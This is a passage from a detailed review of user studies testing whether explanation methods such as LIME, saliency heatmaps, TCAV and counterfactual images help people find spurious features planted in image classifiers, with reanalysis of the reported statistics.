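Because the same students answered twice, a significance test should look only at those who changed their answer. McNemar's test does this. If $b$ students changed in one direction and a smaller number $c$ changed in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

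$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}},$$

which is the chance of a split at least this lopsided if every change were a coin toss. Ribeiro and colleagues give the totals before and after, but not how many students changed in each direction. For trust, the totals fix the difference $b-c$ at 7 and leave four possibilities:

| Stopped trusting the model | Started trusting it | p |
|---|---|---|
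| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

In the bottom row, all ten students who trusted the model stopped trusting it, while three who had distrusted it began to trust it after seeing what it relied on. That is hard to believe, so the true value is probably near the top of the table, but the drop in trust could still not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The result for snow is much firmer, because between 13 and 15 students must have added it and at most two can have dropped it, which puts p below 0.003 in every case.

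The totals also show that noticing the snow and distrusting the model did not always go together. At the end, only two students failed to mention snow but three trusted the model, so at least one trusted it despite noticing the snow. At the start, 17 students distrusted the model but only 12 had mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming the fault. Seeing two mistakes in ten predictions may have been enough for them.

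### What the design leaves open

Every student saw the explanations second, so some of the other 15 students may have noticed the snow just from looking a second time. A second look seems unlikely to account for all 13 who noticed it, but the study can't show how much of the rise was due to LIME.

The study also did not include a sound model, so it could not measure how often students would wrongly reject one (the false alarm rate). This matters more if explanations tend to highlight whatever stands out in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that explanations mark features as important because they are salient, not because they carry information about the label. If that applies to LIME and snowy photographs, LIME might highlight the snow even for a classifier that recognises wolves properly, and the students might have rejected that classifier too.

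The students were also unusually well prepared. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people with machine learning training because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations. The raters were generous too, passing students who named the background as one possibility among several. The students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations had also speculated about other patterns, but they were much more certain afterwards.

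### Predicting the model instead of judging it

Colin and colleagues closed several of these gaps. They ran three tasks with 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk. The husky and wolf task had 242 participants and used the same type of network as the original study, with a similar set of biased photographs. These participants formed eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw a different kind of heatmap, one saw no heatmap, and one saw uninformative maps as a control.

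After a practice session and a quiz on the instructions, each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The five examples and their answers stayed available during the test. Each test also included a repeat of one example, and anyone who got it wrong was excluded from the study.

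They calculated the Utility score after $K$ training examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a new photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without them. The overall Utility combines the three rounds and is about the average of their ratios. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the accuracies were 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without heatmaps, which gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34 and a Utility of 1.34.

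Occlusion scored 1.22 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the photograph, scored 1.20. These three methods scored significantly higher than the group without heatmaps (p < 0.001, p = 0.01 and p = 0.034). The uninformative maps scored 0.95. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but with about 30 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

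An average accuracy of 84% could mean that everyone partly understood the model, or that most people had worked out the snow rule and the rest had not. Someone who knew the rule would predict the model almost perfectly, while someone who only recognised the animals would be right half the time, because the model was wrong on half of the photographs. If everyone was one of these two types, about 26% of people without heatmaps knew the rule by the last round, compared with about 68% of people with Grad-CAM. This estimate is crude, but the difference of 42 percentage points is close to the 48-point rise in the LIME experiment, which tested the same students before and after they saw explanations. The agreement makes it harder to attribute the LIME result to the fixed order or the students' training. False alarms are also less of a concern here, because someone who imagined a rule that the model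 doesn't follow would predict it badly.

### Two foxes

The other two tasks used the same procedure. In one, 240 people learned to predict how a network would sort leaves into two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the other, 241 people tried to predict how an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would label red foxes and kit foxes. The network often confuses the two species, and again half of its answers on the photographs were wrong. The Utility scores were as follows.

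| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the highest possible Utility depends on how well people do unaided. They averaged 61.6% on the huskies without help, so perfect predictions would score 1.62. On the leaves they averaged 75.2%, so the maximum is 1.33, and a score of 1.13 is a better result than it would be on the huskies. Differences in the maximum don't explain the low scores on the foxes, where none of the six methods helped and Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, scored lowest.

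Colin and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing *where* a model looks from *what* it uses there. A heatmap shows only the location. That is enough for the wolves, because a bright patch over the snow and not the animal makes it almost obvious that the model is using the snow. With the foxes, a heatmap may mark the ears of both species. A reviewer then knows that ears matter, but not whether the network responds to how pointed they are or how broad they are at the base, and so can't predict how it will classify the next fox.

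They tested this idea by cutting out the patches that each heatmap rated highest and measuring how alike the patches from the two classes looked, using an automated score that approximates human judgement. Under Grad-CAM, the score was 0.241 for huskies and wolves, 0.312 for leaves and 0.380 for foxes. Across all methods and tasks, heatmaps helped less when the patches looked more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful beyond some threshold of similarity.

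Their own figures don't fit a simple threshold very well. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, had a similarity score of 0.411 on the leaves. That is at least as high as any score on the foxes, yet the method helped people significantly with the leaves (p = 0.03). The correlation also rests on only three tasks, which differed in more than similarity. For example, the husky model had one crude rule because its makers chose photographs to produce it, while the fox network had no planted rule and may combine dozens of small cues.

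*CRAFT* (2022), a follow-up from an overlapping team, makes that second explanation more plausible. It ran the same three tasks with concept explanations, which show groups of image crops that the network treats as similar and so give some idea of what it responds to. On the huskies, the crops alone scored 1.38, and crops combined with maps of their location scored 1.53, with people predicting 95.5% of the model's answers correctly in the last round. On the foxes, the same two displays scored 0.88 and 0.87, and an older concept method scored 0.78. (These scores are relative to the original group without explanations, which was recruited separately.) If the missing "what" were the whole problem, concepts should have helped most on the foxes. Either the crops did not capture the relevant details, or the fox network follows no rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs, in which case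 no explanation of this kind would have worked.

The "where" and "what" distinction still describes a real limit of heatmaps. It just may not be the full reason for this particular failure.

### Why faithful heatmaps were not more useful

Colin and colleagues found that scores on Deletion, a common measure of faithfulness, did not predict which heatmap methods helped people. Deletion removes the pixels a heatmap ranks highest, step by step, and records how quickly the model's score falls. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the most faithful by this measure, and two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better.

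Part of the reason is probably that these measures leave out the person reading the map. The plain gradient map may well show accurately how sensitive the model is to each pixel. But gradients vary sharply from one pixel to the next, so a snowfield that matters as a whole appears as scattered dots, and a reviewer can't tell whether the model uses the snow or some intricate combination of details. SmoothGrad evens out this variation, and Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse that the snow becomes a single blob. The ranking changes on the leaves, where the network seems to rely on veins or the edge of the leaf. There, the plain gradient was among the best methods, while Grad-CAM was too coarse to mark such fine features. Colin and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the table well. It also means a team looking for an unknown bias can't choose the right heatmap in advance,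 because the choice depends on the size of a feature the team hasn't found yet.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) also found a mismatch between faithfulness and usefulness in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They showed 166 technology graduates heatmaps from an ordinary image network. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants estimated how often the network was right and picked which of six images it would classify correctly. Guided backpropagation came first on four of seven mathematical measures, including Deletion, but participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps made the best estimates. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. These differences are modest, and every group saw heatmaps, so the study ranks the three methods but doesn't establish that any of them helped. Trust ratings did not differ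 between the groups.

Kares and colleagues also found that, among people who saw guided backpropagation or LIME heatmaps, estimates were better for objects whose heatmaps scored well on Deletion. Higher scores on other measures went with worse estimates.

These studies don't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because their methods also differ in grain, colour and clutter, any of which could hide its effect. To isolate that effect, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used curves and a simulated AI instead of photographs and real models. The AI sorted each curve into one of two classes according to whether one stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the 200 participants needed the heatmap to know which stretch counted. For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch.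 For the others, it was shifted sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch, but otherwise looked the same.

With exact heatmaps, people predicted 69.0% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The first drop could be chance, but the two lower groups did clearly worse than the group with exact heatmaps. So faithfulness matters once the errors are large, but small differences between methods may not affect readers. With exact heatmaps, some people did very well and others scored near chance, while nobody in the two lower groups got more than 75% right. Worse heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the answers. This supports the interpretation that the husky averages combine people who had found the snow with people who hadn't.

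Most participants who saw a perfect heatmap still did not identify the rule. The heatmap marked the stretch that mattered but not what to look for in it. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people in the exact group named the peaks and valleys, while another 31 described something else, such as a trend. Some participants predicted the answers well but named the wrong pattern, so a good prediction score does not prove that someone has identified the feature.

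### A bias without a place in the picture

Heatmaps did much worse when the fault was not a visible object. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained one face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces and two on skewed sets. In one skewed set the dark-skinned faces all looked straight at the camera, and in the other the light-skinned faces did. Forty people then made 32 comparisons each between heatmaps from pairs of models. They chose the fair model over the model whose dark-skinned training faces all looked at the camera 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance (p = 0.36). They chose the model whose light-skinned training faces all looked at the camera over the fair model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). The test treats each choice as independent although every person made many, so the second result is less certain than its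 p-value suggests, but neither result shows any sign that the heatmaps helped.

The "where" limit would explain this result better than it explains the foxes. All three models should be relying on faces. The bias comes from which poses a model was trained on for each skin tone, and no region of a single photograph corresponds to that. A fair model and a biased one would probably both produce a heatmap with a bright patch over the nose and eyes.

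Snow was also easy to detect because the husky studies showed so many of the model's mistakes. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found benefits in some, but often no effect or even harm. When participants had to judge the model, as in the husky studies, heatmaps usually helped only on cases the model got wrong. Two of the ten cases in the LIME experiment were mistakes, as were half of those in Colin and colleagues' study. A random sample would contain far fewer mistakes if the model's spurious feature seldom caused errors.

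## Reviewers who are not told which bias to look for

The students in the husky experiment had hints, even though nobody told them to look for snow. They saw the model make mistakes, and they were asked how it told the animals apart. A developer who checks a model before release may see no mistakes and have no particular bias in mind. Two user studies from overlapping teams come closer to that situation. The researchers drew pessimistic conclusions from both, but their data only partly support those conclusions.

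### Dog-breed classifiers for sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of the participants reported some experience with machine learning. The classifiers sorted dogs into ten breeds. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

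Participants rated five set-ups. The first was a sound model. In the second, the researchers had reset the network's last layer to random values. The third model had learned from random labels, and the fourth set-up had a sound model classify dog breeds it had never seen. The fifth model had learned from photographs with a spurious feature, in which each breed had its own background, such as snow behind the Great Pyrenees, a canyon behind the beagles and blue sky behind the chihuahuas.

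Random labels, a reset layer and unfamiliar breeds all produce wrong answers, so testers could reject those models without looking at a heatmap. They did reject them, mostly citing the models' incorrect breed names. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2. The background model was harder to fault. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so it presumably named most breeds correctly, leaving the heatmaps as the main clue.

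| Heatmap | Sound model, median (mean) | Background model, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, the mean rating was more than 1.5 points lower for the background model. With Integrated Gradients it was slightly higher. The study had no group without heatmaps, but odd pictures, such as a chihuahua in front of an open sky, are unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because the Integrated Gradients ratings were for the same kind of pictures.

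Participants also gave a reason for each rating. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), they could write their own or choose from a list: a breed was wrong, the breeds were correct, the explanation highlighted the part of the image they expected, or it did not. With every kind of heatmap, most participants said the explanation for the background model had not highlighted the part they expected.

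Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps and relied mainly on the predictions. This is a fair summary of the results for the models that misnamed dogs, but it fits the background model badly. Most people gave the heatmap as their reason when judging that model, and two of the three heatmap types lowered its ratings considerably. However, the testers rejected it less firmly than the other models, and some still recommended it.

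Participants who chose "did not highlight the part I expected" may not have identified the backgrounds as the source of bias, since they could have chosen it because the heatmap was a scatter of dots. Each participant also rated both sound and defective models in the same session, so they could compare heatmaps between models, which someone with a single model can't do.

### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

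Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took more care to establish what each model relied on. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded knee X-rays for arthritis, and classified the ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they altered the training images of one class by pasting on a small hospital tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. If every hand X-ray from before puberty has the tag, a network can learn to classify these images by the tag and ignore the bones.

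To check that it has done so, they calculate a *spurious score*. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for an image $x$ without the planted feature, $s(x)$ the same image with the feature added, and $j$ the class that carried it in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(s(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

As a made-up example, suppose a model assigns 200 X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, then calls 180 of them pre-puberty once the tag is pasted on. Its score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

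This tests feature reliance directly, but only for features the researchers thought of. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may contain other spurious features, which a "normal" model could be using. A reviewer who distrusts a normal model might therefore occasionally be right.

### Three measures of similarity

They then compared heatmaps automatically using SSIM, a visual similarity index on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures differ in which heatmaps they compare.

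| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | The biased model's map of an image with the planted feature, and an ideal map that marks only that feature | The heatmap points to the feature |
| Unknown signal (CCM, for "cause for concern") | The biased and the sound model's maps of an image without the feature | Nothing would alert the reviewer |
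| False alarm (FAM) | The biased and the sound model's maps of an image with the feature | The sound model would look biased too |

For the hand X-rays, the results were as follows.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
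| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues take the unknown-signal scores to mean that heatmaps don't reveal a tag the reviewer isn't looking for. Guided backpropagation fits that reading, because its heatmaps of the two models look much alike. The other three methods don't fit it, because their scores for the tag range from 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets, which is weak similarity or barely above it on the researchers' scale. By the measure's definition, low similarity should count in a method's favor, since it means the biased model's heatmaps look different from the sound model's even when the tag is absent.

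A score of 0.37 isn't necessarily good news, though. A reviewer normally has only one model and can't compare its heatmaps with those of a matching sound model. The heatmaps of two sound models trained from different random starting values might also score 0.37 against each other. Without a baseline for how similar such heatmaps usually are, a low score doesn't support either the pessimistic or the optimistic reading.

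Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) show in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* why these measures need a baseline. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, which carries no information about any model, the unknown-signal measure was 0.996, which is nearly perfect similarity. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at below 0.00023. Both teams used the same index, so the difference presumably comes from how they scaled the pixel values. Whatever the cause, a threshold such as "0.2 to 0.4 is weak" doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

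Adebayo and colleagues only partly discuss a problem with the figures for a *known* tag. They also compared the sound model's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal map, which marks only the tag. For the dog breeds, the SmoothGrad score was 0.73 for the sound model and 0.76 for the biased one. With plain gradients, the sound model scored higher (0.76 against 0.71). So even a reviewer who knows about the tag and checks whether the heatmap marks it would see much the same thing for a model that relies on the tag and one that ignores it. Heatmaps separated the two models better on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.46 for the sound model and 0.67 for the biased one. These results fit Clark and colleagues' argument that explanations tend to mark whatever stands out.

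### Features that leave no mark on the heatmap

A heatmap can only colour what is in the image, so it can't show that a tag is missing, even though the model may treat the missing tag as evidence against the pre-puberty class. LIME and occlusion work by removing parts of an image, so they can't measure the effect of a tag that isn't there. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between that pixel and a baseline, so with the usual black baseline, an empty black corner gets exactly zero. A plain gradient map could in principle mark the corner, because it measures how the model's output would respond to tiny changes in the pixels, but adding a tag is a large change to many pixels at once.

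The reviewer therefore has to either see an image that contains the tag or notice something odd in the heatmaps of images without it. The heatmap also has to explain the pre-puberty score, since the tag counts only towards that age group. If few of the available images have a tag, a small random sample may well contain none, and a hospital whose own X-rays are untagged won't see one when it tests the model on them.

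A highlighted tag is still evidence from only one case. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which most of the COVID-19 images come from a single hospital and have its watermark. To claim that a model relies on the watermark, a reviewer has to generalise to every image that contains it, which is much easier for someone who already suspects the watermark and can collect such images.

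Blur is harder to find even in images that contain it. Across the three datasets, the known-signal scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur, so the heatmaps mostly failed to mark the blurred area. Even a perfect heatmap might not have helped much because, as Colin and colleagues described, heatmaps show where the model finds a feature but not what the feature is. A bright patch over a whole background could mean that the model uses the colour of the grass, an object behind the dog or the sharpness of the picture.

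The size of the drop is less certain than those ranges suggest. An appendix to the same paper has another table for the blur model, with scores of 0.49 to 0.92 under a label the text never defines. If the label refers to the same comparison, the two tables contradict each other.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not heatmaps, and both depend on the user in a similar way. TCAV scores a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It finds the direction inside the network that separates those images from others, then measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected the biased model's reliance on it, though it was less reliable for the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not detect a difference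 between the biased and sound models' scores.

The ACE method proposes concepts automatically, so the user does not have to. It cuts images into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Influence ranking lists the training images that most affect the model's error on a given image. For a tagged X-ray, a biased model's list contains more tagged training images, so a reviewer might spot the pattern, but only if they chose a tagged X-ray to examine. Researchers sometimes judge such a list by the share of its images that belong to the same class as the given image. That share rose when the model was biased, so a reviewer who relied on it would have trusted the biased model more.

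### Two hundred reviewers, half of them warned

In the user study, 200 people judged models that classify dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues write about practitioners, but only 51 of the participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and explicitly told one group about potential spurious signals. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influence rankings. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5.

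| Explanation | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, biased model | Warned, sound model | Warned, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for unwarned reviewers and that only TCAV worked for warned ones. They count an explanation as working if reviewers rejected the biased model. A rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so the unwarned groups did fail by that standard.

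Rejection is a demanding standard, however. Among reviewers who were not warned, every explanation lowered the biased model's median from 4 to 3, and the researchers report all three differences as statistically significant. A developer who moves from "probably fine" to "not sure" may well run another test. With influence ranking, the sound model also got a 3, so this explanation seems to have made people more sceptical in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the sound model at 4, which suggests that something in these explanations counted against the biased model in particular.

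The sound model's ratings also cast doubt on TCAV's success in the warned group. Those reviewers gave the biased model a 2, which counts as rejection, but they gave the sound model only a 3. The one-point gap is the same as without the warning. In signal detection terms, the warning seems to have lowered people's threshold for objecting without making them better at telling the models apart. With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither model's median rating. The similarity scores for the dog breeds suggest a possible reason. If the planted feature was the tag, a warned reviewer who looked for it would have seen it marked in both models.

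The warned reviewers who saw no explanation unexpectedly rated the biased model higher than the sound one, 4 against 3. This may be chance, or the biased model may have made fewer visible mistakes on images that contained the cue it relied on. The researchers judged each explanation against this group. By that measure, TCAV and SmoothGrad both do better among warned reviewers than among unwarned ones, but only because of this group's unexpected ratings.

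These results are medians on a five-point scale, which are crude. In a group of 25 where 13 people choose 4 and 12 choose 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues tested each explanation against no explanation and against the other explanations. They did not report a test of whether the warning widened the gap between the sound and the biased model, which is needed to conclude that explanations work only for people who know what to look for.

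The ratings can't show how many people noticed the bias either. Participants gave a rationale for each rating, but the paper doesn't report how many named the planted feature. It also doesn't specify whether these reviewers saw the tag, the stripe or the blur, which could make a large difference, or how specific the warning was. "Some models rely on irrelevant marks" is a much less specific hint than "this model may rely on a hospital tag." TCAV's charts can also list the spurious feature by name next to the legitimate concepts. If the charts in this study did so, participants could see from the labels what to suspect, and TCAV's advantage may have little to do with how it measures reliance.

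The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. Unwarned reviewers with SmoothGrad or TCAV came to doubt the biased model specifically, but not strongly enough to reject it. The husky students, who were also unwarned, did far better, perhaps because the snow was so conspicuous and the model's mistakes pointed to it.

### Evidence the reviewer can't see

The low unknown-signal scores did not show whether heatmaps of tag-free images contain usable evidence of bias. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by replacing the human reviewer with a second classifier. They trained 100 biased and 100 sound models on simple computer-drawn shapes. The planted feature was a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. The second classifier was trained on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind, then used to classify heatmaps from the remaining models as coming from biased or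 sound models. On images of the affected class without the planted feature, it was right 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the two datasets, it did almost as well on images of unaffected classes.

Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about spurious features, often in a form that people can't perceive. They therefore dispute the claim that explanations are uninformative, but agree that unaided reviewers may get little from them. They had no human participants, so their conclusion about what people can perceive is their own judgement. Their classifier also had an advantage over an unwarned reviewer, because it was trained on labelled heatmaps from 70 models with exactly the same planted feature.

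The face-recognition study by Rodrigues and colleagues provides some human evidence on the same point, since even side-by-side heatmaps did not help people pick out the fair model. The bias in that study is more like the blur than the tag.

Some newer user studies of heatmaps test other abilities. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants which of two objects in a photograph a heatmap pointed to. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. Neither task asks people to find a fault in the model. In the first study, a reviewer could read every heatmap correctly without suspecting a tag that none of the photographs contained.

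## Counterfactual images, concepts and plain examples

Heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a model's prediction, but not which properties of those parts matter. Counterfactual images, which are altered until the prediction changes, and concept explanations are meant to identify those properties. Some newer methods generate images that strongly activate a class. A reviewer can also compare many images with the model's predictions, without using any of these methods.

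To find out which of these works best, researchers need images whose attributes they can vary one at a time. Photographs rarely allow this. For example, if researchers paste a dog into a bamboo forest, participants will immediately suspect the background.

### Animals made of blocks

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program that draws two abstract animals, Peaky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and a pair of limbs at either end. Stretchy's limbs all point outwards, while Peaky has one pair shifted inwards. Researchers can separately set the animal's colour, the background colour, the roundness of the blocks, and the animal's bend, rotation and position. The animals are unfamiliar to everyone, so no participant has an advantage from prior knowledge. Photographs do give some participants that advantage. In the heatmap study by Alqaraawi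 and colleagues, for example, a few people began reasoning about specific horse-riding equipment.

To plant a bias, researchers let the limb positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so that some cases are ambiguous, and make Peakies blue more often than Stretchies. A network that uses colour will get more of the ambiguous cases right.

In the pilot, 30 people with academic degrees studied a grid of 150 such images, arranged in five columns by the model's score. They then rated how plausible they found several statements about what the model used. While 83% confirmed that it used limb position, only 47% identified the planted rotation bias and 43% the colour bias. At least 83% correctly rejected each of two statements about patterns the model did not use, so most of the 43% can't have been people who agreed with everything.

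Schuessler and colleagues wanted roughly this result, because when half the people miss a bias that a network will use, an explanation could help them notice it.

### Three ways to show the same model

Sixt and colleagues used the animals for the largest comparison of these displays. They made colour informative in the ambiguous cases. They also made the blocks' shape go along with limb position in the clear cases, where it added nothing that the limbs didn't already reveal. The trained network classified 96.7% of test images correctly. Changing one attribute at a time gave these results:

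| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Share of the score change that the attribute explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Limb position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the shape of the blocks flips the classifier's prediction about as often as changing the posture does. But rounder blocks shift the score in a fairly consistent direction, whereas a new posture or background shifts it at random. Sixt and colleagues therefore scored limbs, colour and shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but a participant who called the background relevant was not entirely wrong, because changing it sometimes flips the prediction.

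A first study, with usable data from 43 participants, confirmed that the colour bias was hard to find in a sorted grid (49% found it, compared with 86% for the limbs). The main study gave 240 people one of three displays, each with 50 images.

The grid had ten rows and five columns, labelled from "very certain" Peaky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.

The counterfactuals came from an *invertible* network, one that can also run backwards. Its forward part $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the score $f(x)$. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the weights $w$ to the list and running the network backwards produces a new image $\tilde{x}$:

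$$f(x) = w^\top \varphi(x) + b, \qquad \tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\bigr), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^\top w.$$

If $w^\top w$ were 4, a step of $\alpha = 0.5$ would raise the score by 2. Each row of the display showed one animal changing step by step from a high-confidence Peaky classification to a high-confidence Stretchy one. The classifier generates the images itself, without a second model, so the changes come from its own features.

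For the concept display, the researchers decomposed a middle layer's activity into ten components and kept the five that correlated best with the score. Participants saw example images for each component, with the matching region highlighted.

After exclusions, 192 people remained. The table gives the share who classed each attribute correctly.

| | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
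|---|---|---|---|
| Limb position (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

### Why the grid beat the concepts

Four in five of the people who saw concepts called the background relevant, and two in three called colour irrelevant. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the display gave these people a wrong idea of the model rather than leaving them to guess. If colour is the signal and the background is the noise, as in the earlier calculation for the other two displays, $d'$ is about −1.4.

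One problem is that an animal's colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels. One participant pointed out that a highlight over the animal fits any of them, so this kind of concept explanation has the same weakness as a heatmap. Limb position is a relation between parts, and no single region contains it. One person reasoned that if the limbs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the limbs and the ends of the spine, but it highlighted at least the whole animal in every image. In the study, 38 people expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently.

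That explains confusion better than it explains answers that were the opposite of the correct ones. The highlights had a resolution of only 8 by 8 cells, so a patch around an animal would often have covered some of the background too. This may be why so many people thought the background mattered.

The grid also showed the model's answer and certainty for every image, an advantage that had little to do with concepts. At least 51 of the people who used it mentioned this information in their reasoning. The concept display did not arrange images by class because the components correlated too weakly with the score (between 0.21 and 0.34). The result is therefore evidence against highlighted components from one layer of one network, but less clear evidence against concepts in general. In the *CRAFT* experiment, concepts had helped people a great deal with the huskies and wolves, where the snow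 filled a region of its own.

### What the counterfactuals added

Counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.44). By attribute, counterfactuals did better on limbs (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.033) and worse on background (p = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons by attribute, but they corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

The participants' comments suggest why counterfactuals helped with colour. Many people expected every image to fit a rule. One person who used the grid saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peakies and concluded that colour could not be relevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, which was only a tendency and mattered mainly in ambiguous cases. In a counterfactual row, the same animal gets steadily bluer as the score moves towards Peaky, so participants have less need to weigh exceptions. A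 loan officer looking for a tendency in past decisions faces much the same difficulty as the people who used the grid.

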